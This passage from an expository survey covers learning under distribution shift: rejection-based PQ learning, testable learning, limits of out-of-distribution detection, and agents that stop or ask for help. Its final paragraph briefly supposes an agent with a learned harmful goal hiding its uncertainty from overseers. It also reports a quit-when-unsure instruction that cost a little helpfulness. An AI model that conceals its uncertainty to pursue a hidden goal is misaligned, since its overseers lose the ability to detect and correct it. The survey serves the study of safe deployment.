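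The guarantee depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is at most 2ε\* and the rejection rate under P at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

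For intervals, with δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, this allows an error of about 3% and a rejection rate of about 1.5%. With 10,000 of each, the error limit rises to 26%. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the bound on the rejection rate doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 160 million examples of each kind.

These numbers are upper limits, but some of the extra errors and rejections are unavoidable. Without a shift, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues show that against arbitrary test inputs, no learner can get the total of errors and rejections below about √(d/n) for some classes, so halving that total takes four times as much data. When an adversary picks the test inputs, the learner needs that many unlabelled test inputs as well as labelled training examples. If even the best rule in the class errs on a share η of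 inputs, no learner can push errors plus rejections much below √η.

An experiment with handwritten letters tested a variant that uses no labels. The training set contained only lower-case letters, while the test set also included capitals. Most of the letters the variant rejected were capitals, and it was highly accurate on those it accepted. It also coped with an adversary who repeated inputs that the classifier got wrong.

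Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using abstention to excuse a poor training set. Commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph have been very inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned faces. A program that abstained for most dark-skinned people would make fewer errors but would still treat them unfairly. Collecting more varied photographs is better, even if it costs more.

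### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best predictor in a class, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the task easier by letting the learner reject the entire test set. The learner must meet two conditions with high probability:

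- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its predictor's test error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Completeness is a weak requirement. If a hospital trains a model on patients of all ages and then uses it only for children, the model may reject the children even though training covered all of them.

One of their methods compares *moments*, which are the average values of features and of products of features. It rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between training and testing. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close on the test distribution.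 The method works for rules that fit tightly between two such polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it. With 100 features, there are 5,150 moments of degree up to two and about 4.6 million of degree up to four, so the method is practical only for rules for which a low degree is enough.

This covers decision trees and *halfspaces*, which are rules that output "yes" when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a normal one or uniformly random bits. Those distributions have full support, so the problem here is that too few training examples come from some regions.

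Certifying a predictor on new data can take far longer than learning it. A rule is *monotone* if switching a feature on never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, known algorithms learn monotone rules on d random bits in time 2^√d, while any testable learner, which must also certify its predictor, needs time 2^d. For 100 bits, that is about a thousand steps compared with about 10³⁰.

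Two papers from May 2026 extend this work. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if nothing is known about the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets is computationally no easier than rejecting single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has detected a difference between training and test inputs. Their method applies such a learner to smaller and smaller regions until each region either has an accurate predictor, consists almost entirely of test inputs, or contains almost no test inputs. The combined learner rejects only the regions that consist almost entirely of test inputs.

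Efficient testable learning of halfspaces without assumptions about the training distribution would solve a long-standing problem that most researchers believe is intractable. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues also show that it is possible without those assumptions if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of a known training distribution and gives a much faster algorithm for rejecting single inputs. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a region that contains far more of the test inputs than of the training distribution, taking the predictor's answers into account, and removes it. For rules made of s alternatives, each a list of conditions, the running time grows exponentially with the square of the logarithm of s,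 rather than with roughly the square root of s as before. These are theorems about idealised classes, and neither paper gives a guarantee for large neural networks.

### When can a system recognise unfamiliar inputs?

PQ learning needs a batch of test inputs in advance. Many deployed systems instead have to decide, as each input arrives, whether it comes from the training distribution, using only what they learned from training data. This task is called *out-of-distribution detection*.

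Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect inputs from a whole range of unfamiliar distributions. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that none can if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way. The same input could then come from either source, and the training data contain no information about how often the unfamiliar source produces it.

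Fang, Li and colleagues show that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have separate supports, detection is learnable for classes based on fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With a finite list, a learner eventually sees every familiar input and can treat the rest as unfamiliar. Continuous inputs always leave gaps between the training examples, and a new point in a gap could be unfamiliar or could be a familiar input that has not come up yet. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

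Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the picture improves with further assumptions. They separate two questions: whether a detector succeeds once it has enough data, and whether one sample size is enough for every distribution that satisfies the assumptions. In every row of this table, the familiar and unfamiliar supports are disjoint:

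| Further assumption | Succeeds with enough data? | One sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| The familiar or the unfamiliar density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

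The method in the second row assumes that unfamiliar apples always differ by more than 5 grams from every weight that can occur in training. Any weight within 5 grams of a training apple must then be familiar, and the detector flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar apple, and its false alarms disappear as the sample grows. But familiar data alone cannot show that the 5-gram gap exists.

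Commonly used detectors rely on a classifier trained for another purpose. Some flag an input if the classifier's internal features are far from those of the training data, and others if the classifier is unsure of its answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither feature distance nor uncertainty measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can learn to separate cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a standard feature-based detector ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the training classes only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

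Li and colleagues also found that using only the most relevant features improved this kind of detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images were poor for others, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image to look for. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, because a classifier can be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat and confident that an aeroplane is a cat. They report that larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers don't remove the problem.

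*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any detector that reduces an input to one number cannot detect some shifted distributions, because they produce exactly the same distribution of that number as the training data. For example, a detector that measures only average brightness can't distinguish an image from the same image with its pixels shuffled.

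Updating a detector on unlabelled inputs after deployment still requires assumptions, as *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows by comparing two scenarios. Suppose 100 of the latest 1,000 inputs look different. In the first scenario they come from a new disease, and in the second from a new scanner that makes no difference to the diagnosis. All 1,000 inputs count as familiar in the second scenario, so a detector allowed false alarms on at most 5% of familiar inputs can flag only about 50. Since it receives the same data in both scenarios, it can flag at most about 50 of the 100 cases of the new disease.

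### Stopping and asking for help

An agent that notices an unfamiliar situation still has to do something. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert over many steps. The agent gets full demonstrations from a training environment, but from the test environment it gets only the situations the expert passed through, not the expert's actions. For example, a carmaker might have complete records from its own vehicles in one city and only dashcam videos from another.

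SeqRejectron picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of others that also fit them, called validators. The agent follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. With a hundred validators, it stops before departing from the expert's behavior in about 99% of the recorded test runs. If the expert and the validators were all drawn from the same distribution, then by symmetry the chance that the expert would disagree with the agent's policy before any validator did would be at most 1/101. A game-theoretic argument extends this to an expert whom nobody can identify in advance.

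If each step were treated as a separate PQ problem, the amount of data needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. For deterministic policies, SeqRejectron needs an amount that doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided that the total cost of a run stays bounded. The theory counts only costs incurred before the agent stops, but stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway, so someone still has to supply a safe way to stop.

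Another approach is to have agents ask a person for help when they are unsure. A robot that has only made coffee on an empty worktop can't tell from its training whether breaking a vase is good, bad or irrelevant, but its owner can tell it. Researchers tested this in a video game where the coin always lay by the right-hand wall during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the wall" fitted the training equally well. Sophisticated detectors failed to detect when the coin had moved. A simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it worked better.

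The same researchers have proved that an agent with a mentor can avoid irreversible mistakes, eventually perform almost as well as the mentor, and ask for help less and less often. Their results for agents without a mentor require stronger assumptions and a fallback action known to be safe, such as doing nothing.

Researchers tested an instruction telling language-model agents to quit whenever they could not rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, this raised average safety by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The instruction works only if the model recognises the danger and is willing to quit. An agent that has learned a harmful goal may have a reason to hide its uncertainty, so the researchers propose that agents ask for help as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent after deployment.
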